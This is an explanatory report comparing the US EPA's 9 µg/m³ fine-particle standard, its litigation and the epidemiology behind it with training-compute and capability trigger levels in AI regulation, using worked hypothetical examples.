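# Setting a limit when no level is known to be safe: the US fine-particle standard and trigger levels for AI oversight

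## What the fine-particle limit and an AI trigger level each do

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) sets a legal limit on fine-particle pollution in outdoor air under the Clean Air Act. Since 2024 the limit has been a yearly mean of 9 micrograms per cubic metre (µg/m³). EPA had no known safe level on which to base that number, because studies find deaths rising with exposure at every measurable concentration. Lawmakers face a similar problem with artificial intelligence (AI). Some AI laws place duties on a developer once the computation used to train a model passes a set amount, but nobody has shown at what amount serious harm begins. The particle standard limits pollution, whereas the AI trigger level determines when duties apply, and the gaps in the evidence behind them also differ in kind.

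### Fine particles and how EPA measures them

Fine particles, or PM2.5, are airborne particles 2.5 micrometres or less across, much narrower than a human hair. They include many substances, in a mix that varies by region. EPA's page on its particle rules, *National Ambient Air Quality Standards (NAAQS) for PM*, links fine particles to heart attacks and premature death.

Wildland fires are the largest source of fine-particle emissions, at 44 per cent, according to EPA figures in the Office of the Kentucky Attorney General's *Petition for Writ of Certiorari*, a brief in which 25 states ask the Supreme Court to review the present limit. Most of the rest comes from dust, farming, vehicles, industrial processes and the burning of fuel in power plants and boilers. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), which is also challenging the limit, says industry and power plants produce 16 per cent of all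 particle emissions and argues that states can do little about most of the remainder. Such figures generally leave out particles that form in the air from gases such as sulphur dioxide and nitrogen oxides, so they understate what chimneys and exhausts contribute. The national average concentration of fine particles fell from 13.5 to 7.6 µg/m³ over the first two decades of the century.

EPA decides whether an area meets the fine-particle limit by calculating a design value for each qualifying monitor, using a formula set in its regulations. The monitor supplies a mean concentration for each 24 hours. EPA averages these daily values within each quarter, then averages the four quarters to get the annual mean, so that a season with many samples does not outweigh a season with few. The design value is the average of three consecutive annual means, rounded to one decimal place. An area meets a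 limit of 9.0 if the design value at every qualifying monitor is 9.0 or lower. A three-year average of 9.04 rounds down to 9.0 and passes, while 9.05 rounds up to 9.1 and fails.

A hypothetical county has one monitor. In the first year its quarterly means are 10.9, 9.6, 10.8 and 10.3 µg/m³, which average 10.4. The second year has a smoky summer and averages 11.2, and the third averages 9.9. The design value is (10.4 + 11.2 + 9.9) ÷ 3 = 10.5 µg/m³. According to JD Supra, a legal news service, EPA will consider the effect of wildfire smoke on a designation if the state submits an "exceptional event" demonstration for the dates in question. If EPA agreed to disregard the smoke and this lowered the second year's average to 10.6, the design value would drop to 10.3.

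### The levels since 1997 and where the standard stands now

The Clean Air Act requires EPA to set a "primary" standard, which protects public health with an adequate margin of safety. The margin is extra protection against uncertain or undiscovered harms. The Clean Air Scientific Advisory Committee (CASAC), a panel of independent experts, advises the agency. EPA must review each standard every five years and may revise it sooner.

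EPA set its first annual standard for PM2.5 at 15 µg/m³ in 1997 and kept that level in 2006. It lowered the standard to 12 µg/m³ in 2012, though some accounts give the year as 2013 because the official notice appeared that January. EPA kept the standard at 12 in December 2020, then lowered it to 9 on 7 February 2024. The separate 24-hour standard has been 35 µg/m³ since 2006.

States and industry groups challenged the cut to 9 in court. EPA defended its rule at the hearing in December 2024, but in an unusual reversal it asked the judges to strike the rule down in November 2025, under a new administration. The federal appeals court in Washington refused and unanimously upheld the limit on 26 June 2026 (Vargas, 2026, *D.C. Circuit Upholds EPA's 2024 Fine Particulate Matter Standard*).

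The states and business groups challenging the standard then filed separate petitions with the Supreme Court on 28 August 2026, and the federal government has since filed a brief supporting them. In late November, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce still listed the case as pending, with no order from the Court among the case documents. Both groups ask whether EPA may revise a standard ahead of the five-year schedule without a "thorough review" of the science. The states also ask whether the Act bars EPA from considering costs when it decides on an early revision, while the business groups ask whether EPA must consider them. Neither group asks the Court to decide whether 9 is the right number.

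A second dispute concerns EPA's delay in deciding which areas meet the standard. After EPA changes a standard, it must designate every area of the country as "attainment" (the area meets the standard), "nonattainment" (it does not, or it adds to a violation nearby) or "unclassifiable" (the data are not enough to tell). EPA missed the 7 February 2026 deadline for the limit of 9. Health and environmental groups sued, and on 17 July 2026 a federal district court in California ordered the agency to issue final designations by 6 February 2027. On 2 October 2026, EPA told the states which designations it intended to make, according to its *Particle Pollution Designations for the 2024 Revised Annual PM2.5 NAAQS*. Jones (2026), in *EPA PM2.5 Ruling Sets 2027 Compliance Path*, reports that EPA is appealing the court's order, but cites no filing.

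### One county at 10.5 µg/m³

Under a limit of 12 µg/m³, the invented county passes with 1.5 to spare, and EPA designates it as attainment. The state must show how it will keep the county in attainment. A company needs a permit to build a large plant, and to get one it must show that its emissions will not cause or contribute to a violation. Nobody has to lower the concentration, and residents continue to breathe air with about 10.5 µg/m³ of fine particles.

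Under a limit of 9 µg/m³, the same county with the same air fails by 1.5 µg/m³. The state has a year from the new standard to recommend a designation. EPA may accept the recommendation or, after giving the state 120 days' notice, change it. Once EPA has designated the county as nonattainment, the state has 18 months to submit a plan. The plan must bring the design value down from 10.5 to 9.0, a cut of about 14 per cent, through measures such as tighter emission limits on existing plants. Anyone who builds a large new plant in the county must fit the strictest available controls and secure matching reductions from other sources.

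The Act gives a county in this position until the end of the sixth calendar year after designation to meet the limit, so a county whose designation takes effect in 2027 has until the end of 2033. If the county misses the deadline, EPA moves it into a stricter class, with heavier controls and more time. A state that fails to submit a plan risks losing federal highway money.

As of December 2026, the county is between the two cases. The limit of 9 is in force, but according to the consultancy ALL4, no nonattainment areas exist under it yet. The state therefore doesn't have to write a clean-up plan for this limit. But a company that applies for a permit must already take the limit into account, and the county's air exceeds it before the plant emits anything.

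### Training compute and capability thresholds

An AI model like those behind chatbots consists mainly of a very large set of numbers, called parameters. Developers train the model by running text through it in small pieces, called tokens, and adjusting the parameters so that it gets better at predicting the next token. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations in that process, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is one addition or one multiplication.

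A rule of thumb gives the approximate total:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. Making the prediction takes about two, one multiplication and one addition, and working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more.

Suppose a developer trains a model with 200 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens. The training compute is 6 × (2 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 1.8 × 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP). The developer can check this figure against the length of the training run, which should be about 52 days on 10,000 chips that each achieve 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second in practice.

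The formula gives only a first estimate. Many recent models use just a fraction of their parameters on each token, and only that fraction should be counted. If the invented model used 40 billion of its 200 billion parameters on each token, the total would drop to 3.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Developers also train models further after this first stage, for instance by rewarding good answers to problems, and the formula omits that computation. A law that uses training compute therefore has to define which computation counts. The European Union's AI Act uses a figure of 10²⁵ FLOP, and the invented model falls above or below it depending on how many parameters it uses on each token.

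Lawmakers and companies can also set a capability threshold, which is defined by what a model can do, such as "gives real help to someone planning a serious cyberattack". Nobody can measure this directly, so someone has to choose tests that stand for the capability, run them, and decide which result counts as reaching the threshold. If a model breaks into a simulated company network in seven of twenty attempts, the wording of the threshold will probably not settle whether the model has reached it. The result also depends on the tools and time that the testers allow. Testers can test a model only once it exists at least in part, whereas a developer can estimate compute before training starts.

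A risk threshold sets the highest acceptable probability of a harm of a given size, such as a one-in-a-million chance per year of an accident that kills a thousand people. To apply it to a model, a regulator would need an estimate of that probability, which training compute and test results do not provide by themselves.

### Limits and trigger levels

A limit is a level that it is unlawful to exceed. EPA's *Air Quality Designations for Particle Pollution* defines the air standards as limits, the "maximum allowable concentrations" of a pollutant outdoors. A trigger level is a level at which duties such as reporting, testing or review begin, and exceeding it is lawful.

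Suppose a law sets a trigger level at 10²⁵ FLOP. The invented model, at 1.8 × 10²⁵, is over it. Its developer must then meet the law's requirements for models above that level, such as notifying a regulator, testing the model for dangerous abilities and reporting serious incidents. Once it has done so, the developer may sell the model and use ten times as much compute on the next one, because the law doesn't require it to get back below 10²⁵.

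Exceeding the air limit also creates duties, as the county's case shows, but their purpose is different. The county's plan has to bring the design value down to 9.0, and the obligations continue until it does. The limit exists to reduce the fine particles people breathe, though it does so indirectly, because the monitor measures outdoor air at a fixed place and people spend much of their time elsewhere. An AI developer can meet every duty that a trigger level brings while its compute keeps rising.

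When a model reaches a trigger level and is reviewed, regulators with the power to do so might still forbid its release. The ban would rest on what the review found about that model, so another model with the same training compute could still go on sale. Capability thresholds can work similarly when a company promises to hold a model back until certain safeguards are in place, since the promise does not rule out releasing a model with that capability.

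### Harm at every measured level, and harm with an unknown starting point

For some poisons, experiments show a dose below which there is no effect, and a regulator can set a limit safely below it. No such level is known for fine particles or AI models, though the reasons differ.

Fine particles are a case of no-threshold harm, meaning that researchers find harm at every exposure they can measure. They compare death or illness among people who breathe different concentrations to estimate a concentration-response curve, which relates concentration to risk. If there were a threshold, the curve would be flat up to some concentration and then rise, but the curves for fine particles have no flat stretch within the range of the data. EPA can therefore estimate what a change in the limit would achieve. Jones reports that EPA projected that lowering the limit from 12 to 9 would save about 4,500 lives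 a year by 2032. A limit of 8 would be expected to save even more, so the curve does not determine where EPA should set the limit.

The finding holds only for the range of concentrations studied. Much of the evidence in any study lies around its study mean, the long-term average concentration in the places and years it covers, and there is less evidence for the cleanest air. Nobody can rule out a threshold below the lowest concentrations that people in the studies breathed. The Office of the Kentucky Attorney General uses this to argue, on the states' behalf, that the scientific uncertainty grows as the standard is lowered.

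When a threshold is unknown, nobody has the evidence to say whether a safe level exists or where it lies. This is true of training compute, since no one has a curve relating a model's compute to the number of people it harms. Serious harm might begin abruptly at some scale, build up gradually from small models, or depend mostly on who uses a model and for what. A regulator who raised a trigger level from 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ FLOP could count the models that would no longer have to report, but could not say how many more deaths or cyberattacks to expect.

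## Population studies of fine particles at low concentrations

The concentration-response curve for fine particles comes mostly from cohort studies, in which researchers follow a large group of people for years and record who dies. These studies now cover tens of millions of people in the United States, Canada and Europe, many of whom breathe air with less than 12 µg/m³ of fine particles. Estimates of how steeply deaths rise with concentration in that range differ considerably.

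### How a cohort study estimates risk

People can't practically carry air monitors for a decade, so researchers estimate their exposure from where they live. They use the average concentration at each person's home address, postal code or city, taken either from monitors or from a computer model that estimates concentrations between monitors. They follow the group through death records and compare death rates at different concentrations.

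People in dirtier places may also differ in other traits that affect how long they live. Such a trait is called a confounder. Smoking is an example, because it raises the risk of death and may be more common where the air is worse. Suppose 10,000 women aged 70 live in each of two towns, one at 8 µg/m³ and the other at 18 µg/m³. In one year 200 die in the cleaner town and 220 in the dirtier one, a ratio of 1.10. But 13 per cent of the women in the dirtier town smoke, against 10 per cent in the cleaner one, and smokers die at twice the rate of non-smokers. The extra smokers alone would produce a ratio of about 1.03. If the researchers compare smokers with smokers and non-smokers with non-smokers, they find a ratio of 1.07 for pollution.

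Most cohort studies make many such adjustments at once with a Cox proportional-hazards model. The hazard is the rate at which people who are still alive die at a given moment. The model assumes that

hazard = baseline hazard × e^(β × concentration + terms for the confounders)

and a computer finds the β that best fits the recorded deaths. The hazard ratio for an extra 10 µg/m³ is then e^(10β). A hazard ratio of 1.07 means that people who breathe 10 µg/m³ more die at a 7 per cent higher rate than otherwise similar people. In this basic form the model gives every extra microgram the same proportional effect, so it cannot reveal a threshold. To look for one, researchers replace the single β with a spline, a flexible curve that can flatten or steepen along its length.

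### The first two American cohorts

Dockery and colleagues followed 8,111 adults in six American cities for 14 to 16 years in what became known as the Harvard Six Cities study. Their paper, *An association between air pollution and mortality in six U.S. cities* (1993), adjusted for smoking and other risks and reported a death rate 26 per cent higher in the most polluted city than in the least polluted. Pope and colleagues then added pollution data to the records of 552,138 adults who had joined an American Cancer Society study in 1982. *Particulate air pollution as a predictor of mortality in a prospective study* (1995) reported a death rate 17 per cent higher in the areas with the most fine particles than in those with the least. Fine-particle levels differed by 18.6 µg/m³ in the first comparison and 24.5 µg/m³ in the second, so the death rate rose by roughly 13 and 7 per cent respectively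 per 10 µg/m³.

EPA relied on both studies when it set the first PM2.5 standard in 1997, and critics in Congress and industry demanded the data. Harvard and the Cancer Society instead gave access to a team chosen by the Health Effects Institute, a non-profit body funded half by EPA and half by makers of vehicles and engines. In the institute's *Reanalysis of the Harvard Six Cities Study and the American Cancer Society* (2000), the team reported that it had reproduced both results almost exactly, finding increases in mortality of 28 and 18 per cent. Most of the many alternative models it tried made little difference. But in the Cancer Society data, the estimate for fine particles shrank when the team added sulphur dioxide, a gas that also comes from burning fuel, or accounted for similarities between neighbouring cities. The team concluded that more than one component of city air may be responsible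 for the deaths.

### Sixty-one million Medicare beneficiaries

The two early studies provided little evidence about clean air, because American cities had little of it in the 1970s and 1980s. *Air Pollution and Mortality in the Medicare Population* (Di, Wang and colleagues, 2017) had far more data at low concentrations. Medicare, the federal health insurance programme for older Americans, covers more than 96 per cent of people aged 65 or over. The researchers followed all 60.9 million beneficiaries in that age group in the continental United States from 2000 to 2012. The data covered 460 million person-years (a person-year is one person followed for one year) and 22.6 million deaths.

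To estimate exposure, the team trained a neural network on readings from 1,928 monitors and on satellite, weather and land-use data. The network predicted daily concentrations for every square kilometre of the country, and the team assigned each person the yearly average for their ZIP code (postal code). The team then compared people of the same sex, race and age group who had the same status under Medicaid, the insurance programme for people with low incomes. They also adjusted for ozone and for 15 traits of the ZIP code or county, including income, education and smoking rates.

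Each increase of 10 µg/m³ in fine particles was associated with a 7.3 per cent rise in deaths (95 per cent confidence interval 7.1 to 7.5). When the researchers included only person-years with less than 12 µg/m³ of fine particles and less than 50 parts per billion of ozone, the figure rose to 13.6 per cent (13.1 to 14.1). More than half of the person-years were below 12 µg/m³, so chance is unlikely to explain the result. The effect among Black beneficiaries was about three times as large as in the population as a whole.

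Di and colleagues also fitted a spline. The curve was almost straight, and they saw no sign of a threshold down to about 5 µg/m³. However, the lowest part of the curve is based on little data, because only about 5% of the country's annual averages were below 6.2 µg/m³.

### From a hazard ratio to a number of deaths

These hazard ratios give a rough idea of what a cut from 12 to 9 µg/m³ might achieve. Take one million older people, of whom 50,000 die each year, which is close to the death rate in the Medicare data. Suppose the concentration that all of them breathe falls by 3 µg/m³. A hazard ratio for 10 µg/m³ has to be scaled down to 3, and the direction reversed because pollution is falling:

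share of deaths avoided = 1 − (hazard ratio)^(−3/10)

The ratio for the whole population gives a fall in deaths of 1 − 1.073^(−0.3) = 0.021, or 2.1 per cent, which is about 1,050 fewer deaths each year. The ratio for air below 12 µg/m³ gives a fall of 1 − 1.136^(−0.3) = 0.0375, or 3.75 per cent, which is about 1,880 fewer deaths each year.

Within the confidence intervals, these totals vary by only 30 or 60 deaths in either direction, but switching between the two ratios changes them by more than 800. The study is so large that chance is a minor source of error, and confidence intervals don't account for larger sources, such as a missing confounder or an error in exposure.

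It isn't obvious which ratio to use. The higher one comes from the relevant range of concentrations, and Di and colleagues took it to mean that each microgram removed does more good in cleaner air. But a cut-off at 12 probably excludes most residents of most big American cities, as Boogaard, Crouse and colleagues point out in *Assessing Adverse Health Effects of Long-Term Exposure to Low Levels* (2024). The people left in the sample live more often in small towns and rural areas, where residents tend to be poorer and have less access to health care, so the same air may do them more harm.

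Both totals also assume that the particles cause the deaths and that the benefit is immediate. The calculation does not estimate how much longer the people counted as saved would live.

### Three projects below the old limit

The Health Effects Institute paid for three large projects on low concentrations, which began in 2016 and published their final reports in 2021 and 2022. Dominici led the American project, which extended the Medicare data to 2016 (Dominici 2022). Michael Brauer led the Canadian project and Bert Brunekreef the European one. The European team analysed 15 traditional cohorts, whose members had answered questions about smoking and other habits, separately from seven much larger administrative cohorts assembled from census and population registers. Boogaard and colleagues, most of whom work at the Institute, put the results on a common scale, per 5 µg/m³ of fine particles.

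| Project | People | Study mean (µg/m³) | Rise in deaths per 5 µg/m³, everyone | Rise per 5 µg/m³, people below 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States (Medicare) | 68.5 million | 10 | 3.1–3.7%, depending on method | 11.0–16.9%, depending on method |
| Canada | 7.1 million | 8 | 4.1% | 3.1% |
| Europe, traditional cohorts | 325,000 | 15 | 13.0% | 29.6% |
| Europe, administrative cohorts | 28 million | 8–19 | 5.3% | 9.5% |

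All three teams found that deaths rose with concentration among people exposed to less than 12 µg/m³. The size of the rise is much less certain. Di and colleagues found a rise of 13.6 per cent for each 10 µg/m³, which is equivalent to 6.6 per cent for each 5 µg/m³. The later Medicare estimates for low concentrations are about 1.7 to 2.6 times that, although they come from largely the same population. Using them in the worked example would raise the estimate of deaths avoided from 1,880 a year to between about 3,000 and 4,500.

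### Disagreement about the curve's shape

If the curve is a straight line, each microgram removed saves about as many lives as the last. If it is steeper at low concentrations, which epidemiologists call supralinear, each further cut saves more lives than the one before. If it is flatter at low concentrations, or sublinear, each further cut saves fewer. The three projects produced examples of all three shapes.

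Dominici's team found a nearly straight line below 12 µg/m³, but other analyses of Medicare data have found different shapes. Cork, Mork and Dominici (2023), in *Methods for Estimating the Exposure-Response Curve to Inform the New Safety Standards*, applied several statistical methods to the records of 68 million beneficiaries. Two flexible methods gave a curve that rose steeply at low concentrations and levelled off at higher ones. With one of the two, deaths fell only gradually as concentrations dropped from 12 to 9 µg/m³, then fell sharply below 9. Yet a 2024 update of the World Health Organization's evidence review, *Long-Term Exposure to Particulate Matter and Mortality*, lists a Medicare analysis with a sublinear curve and lower relative risks below about 10 µg/m³. The shape evidently depends heavily on the exposure model, the adjustments and the type of curve researchers choose.

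Canada has some of the cleanest air of any country with such records, and its results are the most puzzling. According to the project's final report, *Mortality-Air Pollution Associations in Low Exposure Environments (MAPLE)* (2022), risk rose from 2.5 to 4.5 µg/m³, stayed flat up to 8, and rose again above that. The team also fitted a smoother type of curve that cannot level off and then rise again, and it rose continuously from the lowest concentrations. Much of the case for harm at 2.5 µg/m³ therefore depends on assuming that the flat stretch is an artefact of the data. When the researchers looked only at people exposed to less than 10 µg/m³, about 70 per cent of the cohort, they found no overall association with deaths. Boogaard and colleagues call this an inconsistency "that is not readily explained".

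The European curves were steeper at low concentrations, but their shapes varied widely between countries. Most of the evidence below 10 µg/m³ came from Norway and Stockholm.

The three teams tried to remove the differences in method by running a joint analysis of 81 million people aged 65 or over, with the same exposure model and, as far as possible, the same adjustments. Differences in method accounted for only a little of the disagreement. Deaths rose by 2.5 per cent for each 5 µg/m³ increase in fine particles in the United States, 3.9 per cent in Canada and 4.2 per cent in Europe. The curve was sublinear for Medicare and supralinear for Canada and Norway, so the combined curve was very uncertain below 7 µg/m³.

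The harm from fine particles may also depend on what they are made of, since a microgram of soot need not do the same damage as a microgram of soil. *Carbonaceous Components Underlying Wildfire Smoke PM2.5-Associated Mortality in Older U.S. Adults*, a 2026 analysis, separated wildfire smoke from other fine particles. Each extra microgram of smoke was associated with a 3.2 per cent rise in deaths, compared with 0.9 per cent for other fine particles. Two counties with the same design value could therefore face quite different risks.

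In *Low-Level PM2.5 Exposure and Mortality in the Medicare Cohort*, Hess and Chan (2025) compared 2.8 million beneficiaries who had died with ten times as many who had not, within each tenth of the exposure range. In the cleanest tenth, they found raised mortality only among Native Americans. This is the most direct recent challenge to the idea that risk rises for everyone at the lowest concentrations. But exposure varies less within a tenth of the population than across the whole population, so a small effect would be easier to miss.

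Outside the three projects, most recent reviews still favour the view that harm has no visible threshold. *Invisible exposure, visible harm*, a 2026 review of air pollution and heart disease, cites an average 8 per cent rise in deaths per 10 µg/m³ and describes a curve that is steepest at low to moderate concentrations. Worldwide estimates depend heavily on the low end of the curve. The Canadian team used its results to redraw the global curve in *How low can you go*, and Boogaard and colleagues report that the new version raised the estimated global toll by 1.5 million deaths a year.

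### Why a threshold is hard to detect

Di and colleagues found no threshold down to 5 µg/m³, and the Canadian team found no clear evidence of one down to 2.5 µg/m³. Neither result rules out a threshold, because very few people breathe air that clean for years, and those who do tend to live in remote places. Even in the Canadian cohort, only one person in twenty had an average exposure below 3.9 µg/m³. Small numbers can produce implausible results. In the Dutch part of the European project, only about 27,000 people lived below 12 µg/m³, and an extra 5 µg/m³ appeared to cut their deaths by 83 per cent.

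Errors in estimating exposure also hide a threshold. Suppose risk is flat up to 6 µg/m³ and then rises by 1 per cent for each further microgram. Researchers assign 5 µg/m³ to everyone in a large ZIP code, but half of the residents breathe 3 and the other half 7. Those at 7 have a 1 per cent higher risk, so the ZIP code has 0.5 per cent more deaths even though its assigned concentration is below the threshold. If errors were this large everywhere, the estimated risk would start rising at 4 µg/m³ instead of 6, and more gradually at first. The problem is probably worst where the air is cleanest, because rural areas have few monitors and large ZIP codes. Boogaard and colleagues report that ZIP codes average 24 square kilometres in Los Angeles County and 268 in Texas.

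A third difficulty would remain even with perfect measurements, because people differ in how much pollution they can tolerate. In a hypothetical population of a million, 100,000 people have a threshold at each whole number from 1 to 10 µg/m³. Anyone whose air reaches their threshold takes on the same extra risk. At 4 µg/m³, 400,000 people face that risk, and at 9 µg/m³, 900,000 do. Deaths therefore rise in a straight line as the concentration increases, even though every person has a threshold. A level safe for everyone would have to be below the threshold of the most sensitive person, and it is hard to find that level from the population curve.

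Cork and colleagues simulated populations in which pollution had no effect below 5 µg/m³ and found that few of seven common statistical methods could recover this pattern. A break-point model, combined with weighting to balance the confounders, found the threshold only when the link between confounders and pollution was simple. A matching method found it on average in the complicated cases. The simulated populations had at most 10,000 members, so the methods might do better with millions. But when the researchers ran the break-point models on the real Medicare data, the calculation did not converge.

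The Canadian data are ambiguous in the same way. The team tried models with thresholds at various concentrations, and a threshold at 8 µg/m³ matched the deaths exactly as well as one at 2.5 µg/m³, the lowest exposure in the cohort. A more flexible curve fitted better than either.

This uncertainty matters little for the move from 12 to 9 µg/m³, because a threshold at 4 or even 8 would be below both limits and would not reduce the benefit of the change. It would matter for a proposed limit of 8 or lower, since cuts below the threshold would save no lives.

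### Confounding and the replies to it

Critics' more basic objection, which applies at every concentration, is that something other than fine particles may be causing the deaths. Soon after the first two cohort studies appeared, reviewers suggested that the researchers had not fully accounted for smoking and lack of exercise. The Medicare studies are more vulnerable to this objection than the early ones because Medicare does not record whether a person smokes, so researchers have to use average smoking rates for an area. As in the example of the two invented towns, a smoking rate three percentage points higher can raise deaths by about 3 per cent, which is a large part of a 7 per cent effect.

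Di and colleagues replied with a telephone survey of 57,154 Medicare beneficiaries that did ask about smoking and income. Neither was significantly associated with fine particles, and a trait that does not vary with pollution cannot confound the comparison, though a survey may miss a small difference. The Canadian project offers a stronger check because 540,900 members of a health survey had reported their smoking, drinking, diet, weight and exercise. In this group, deaths rose by 6.0 per cent for each additional 5 µg/m³ of fine particles before adjustment for these factors, and by 4.2 per cent after it. The factors therefore explained nearly a third of the apparent effect, and the remainder was about the same as the estimate from the main Canadian cohort.

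In Europe, the 15 cohorts with data on personal habits gave a higher estimate than the administrative cohorts without such data, the opposite of what critics would predict. But *Disentangling associations between multiple environmental exposures and all-cause mortality*, a 2024 European study, found lower estimates in three traditional cohorts than in the administrative ones, and these lower estimates were not statistically significant.

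A newer criticism concerns the steep slope at low concentrations. In *Model misspecification, measurement error, and apparent supralinearity in the concentration-response relationship*, Glasgow, Ramkrishnan and Smith (2024), three economists at the consultancy NERA, simulated 100 cities, each with 10,000 men aged 60, in which risk rose in a straight line with concentration. They then added complications one at a time. The line could falsely appear steeper at the low end if cleaner places had a more toxic mix of particles, if fine particles stood in for some other hazard, or if the measurements contained certain errors. The simulations show that researchers could make this mistake, but not that any in Canada or Europe did. In two of the three cases, the particles still do harm at every concentration, but the same cut in pollution no longer brings a larger benefit where the air is already clean.

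Other pollutants are harder to rule out than smoking, because they often come from the same engines and chimneys as the particles. The Health Effects Institute's team had this problem with sulphur dioxide in 2000, and the low-exposure projects had it again. In Canada, fine particles were associated with deaths only in the third of the data with the highest ozone. In the European administrative cohorts, the effect of fine particles vanished once the researchers adjusted for nitrogen dioxide, which in cities comes largely from vehicles, while the effect of nitrogen dioxide remained. In the traditional European cohorts and in Medicare, the estimate for particles shrank but did not disappear.

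More elaborate statistics cannot fully separate pollutants that rise and fall together. In *Evaluating the impact of long-term exposure to fine particulate matter on mortality*, Wu, Braun and colleagues (2020) argue from five methods that the link in the Medicare data is causal, but only under a set of assumptions. This is one reason researchers also study what happens when pollution suddenly falls. Separating the pollutants matters because, if nitrogen dioxide from traffic causes some of the deaths that the cohort studies attribute to particles, a county that reaches 9 µg/m³ by controlling dust will save fewer lives than the hazard ratio predicts.

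## Natural experiments and laboratory studies of fine particles

Cohort studies cannot rule out an unmeasured confounder or fully separate the effect of fine particles from that of other pollutants. A larger cohort would have the same problems, so researchers also compare places before and after the air improved, match similar places within the Medicare records, and expose volunteers and animals to particles in the laboratory.

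### Deaths after pollution falls

Accountability studies test whether health improved after a policy or a plant closure cleaned the air. A simple before-and-after comparison would mislead, because deaths from heart disease were already falling as treatment improved and fewer people smoked. Many of these studies therefore use difference-in-differences. Suppose yearly deaths per 1,000 older people fall from 50 to 46 in counties that had to clean up their air, and from 48 to 45 in counties that did not. Deaths fell by 4 in the clean-up counties, but a fall of 3 would probably have happened anyway, which leaves a fall of 1 death per 1,000 to attribute to cleaner air. Lasting differences between the counties, such as poverty, cancel out in the subtraction. The method fails if something else changed at the same time in only one set of counties, such as healthy residents moving away.

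EPA began enforcing its first annual standard, 15 µg/m³, in 2005, and only counties in nonattainment had to clean up. *Estimating Causal Effects of Particulate Matter Regulation on Mortality* (Sanders and colleagues, 2020) compared deaths among people aged 65 or over in those counties with deaths in the attainment counties. Relative to the attainment counties, fine particles in the nonattainment counties fell by 1.59 µg/m³ and deaths by 0.93 per cent (95 per cent confidence interval 0.10 to 1.77). The hazard ratio that Di and colleagues found for the whole Medicare population predicts a fall of 1 − 1.073^(−0.159), or 1.1 per cent. Two very different methods give nearly the same estimate, although the confidence interval includes an effect about a tenth as large.

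That result mainly concerns counties that started above 15 µg/m³. EPA's *Reconsideration of the National Ambient Air Quality Standards for Particulate Matter* (2024), the rule that cut the limit to 9, also cites a fall of about 0.5 deaths per 1,000 in the attainment counties, where concentrations began below 12. This is weaker evidence, because the attainment counties were the comparison group.

Corrigan and colleagues (2018), in *Fine particulate matters*, provide better evidence about cleaner air. They compared deaths from heart and circulatory disease in 2000–2004 with those in 2005–2010. Each 1 µg/m³ fall in concentration was associated with 1.10 fewer such deaths a year per 100,000 people. The reduction was 1.96 in attainment counties (0.77 to 3.15) and 0.59 in nonattainment counties, where the interval included zero. The attainment-county result suggests that cleaner places still benefit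 from further reductions, though some of these counties may have begun between 12 and 15 µg/m³. The difference between the two groups was not statistically significant, so it does not establish that cleaner places benefit more.

The EPA rule cites a third study with a low starting concentration. Henneman and colleagues (2019) studied the retirement of coal-fired power plants while the mean concentration fell from 10.0 µg/m³ in 2005 to 7.2 in 2012. Hospital admissions for heart attack, stroke and heart failure fell among people aged 65 or over. Henneman and colleagues did not count deaths, and some places may have been above 12 µg/m³ when the mean was 10.0.

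Estimates of the benefit differ more in size than in direction. *The impact of PM2.5 on mortality in older adults*, a 2020 study of coal-plant retirements, attributed a 1.7 per cent fall in monthly mortality to the drop in fine particles using one method, and a 3.6 per cent fall to the closures using another. The paper acknowledges that results differ between studies, and even between methods within a single study.

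It is also hard to separate the effects of different pollutants with these designs, since a policy rarely removes particles alone. Barreca, Neidell and Sanders studied the Acid Rain Program, which limited sulphur dioxide from power plants. Deaths fell in the affected counties relative to others, and the gap grew over time. The programme had no significant effect on where people lived or on employment, so migration and job changes are less likely to explain the result. But sulphur dioxide is a pollutant as well as a source of fine particles, so Barreca and colleagues had to rely on the causes of death to argue that the particles were responsible. Yorifuji and colleagues (2016) also found that deaths fell in Tokyo after it introduced diesel controls, compared with Osaka, which had none, but diesel engines emit nitrogen dioxide as well as particles.

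### Matching similar places in the Medicare data

When no policy provides a comparison, researchers can try to construct one from existing records. For example, they can estimate the chance that each place has dirty air, given its other traits. This estimate is called a propensity score. They then compare places with dirty air to places with clean air that have the same score.

This example uses 200 invented ZIP codes, half of them poor and half rich. Sixty of the poor ones have dirty air and 40 have clean air, while 20 of the rich ones have dirty air and 80 have clean air. The table gives yearly deaths per 1,000 older residents.

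| ZIP codes | Propensity score | Deaths, dirty air | Deaths, clean air |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor | 0.6 | 60 | 57 |
| Rich | 0.2 | 40 | 38 |
| All, unmatched | – | 55 | 44.3 |

Without matching, deaths are 24 per cent higher where the air is dirty, mostly because those ZIP codes are poorer. When researchers compare only ZIP codes with the same score, the difference is 5 per cent. With only one trait to match on, they could have compared poor ZIP codes with poor ones and rich with rich, without using a score. The score is useful when there are dozens of traits and hardly any two places match on all of them.

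Fine-particle concentrations vary continuously, so Wu and colleagues used a generalised score, which estimates how likely each ZIP code was, given its traits, to have the concentration it actually had. According to Boogaard and colleagues, Dominici's Medicare project team used such scores for matching, for weighting and as an adjustment in a regression, and compared the results with those of two conventional regressions. The five methods gave very similar estimates of the average effect in the whole population, but their estimates differed much more below 12 µg/m³, the range where EPA had to set its limit.

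All five methods used the same records and the same list of confounders, so their close agreement on the average effect is reassuring about the statistics but doesn't rule out bias from unrecorded confounders. If the dirty ZIP codes in the example also had more smokers, and nobody had recorded smoking, matching would not remove that difference. *The association between long-term exposure to low-level PM2.5 and mortality*, an Australian study, makes this point about weighting by propensity scores, which adjusts only for measured confounders and unmeasured ones that closely track them. The model that produces the scores must also be right. *Emulating causal dose-response relations between air pollutants and mortality*, a 2021 analysis of Medicare data, relied on that assumption when it found harm below the national standards.

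Researchers can sometimes test for a missing confounder. Pollution on the days after a person dies cannot have caused the death, so an association between the two would reveal a fault in the model. According to EPA, Schwartz and colleagues ran this check in two studies of daily deaths and found no such association.

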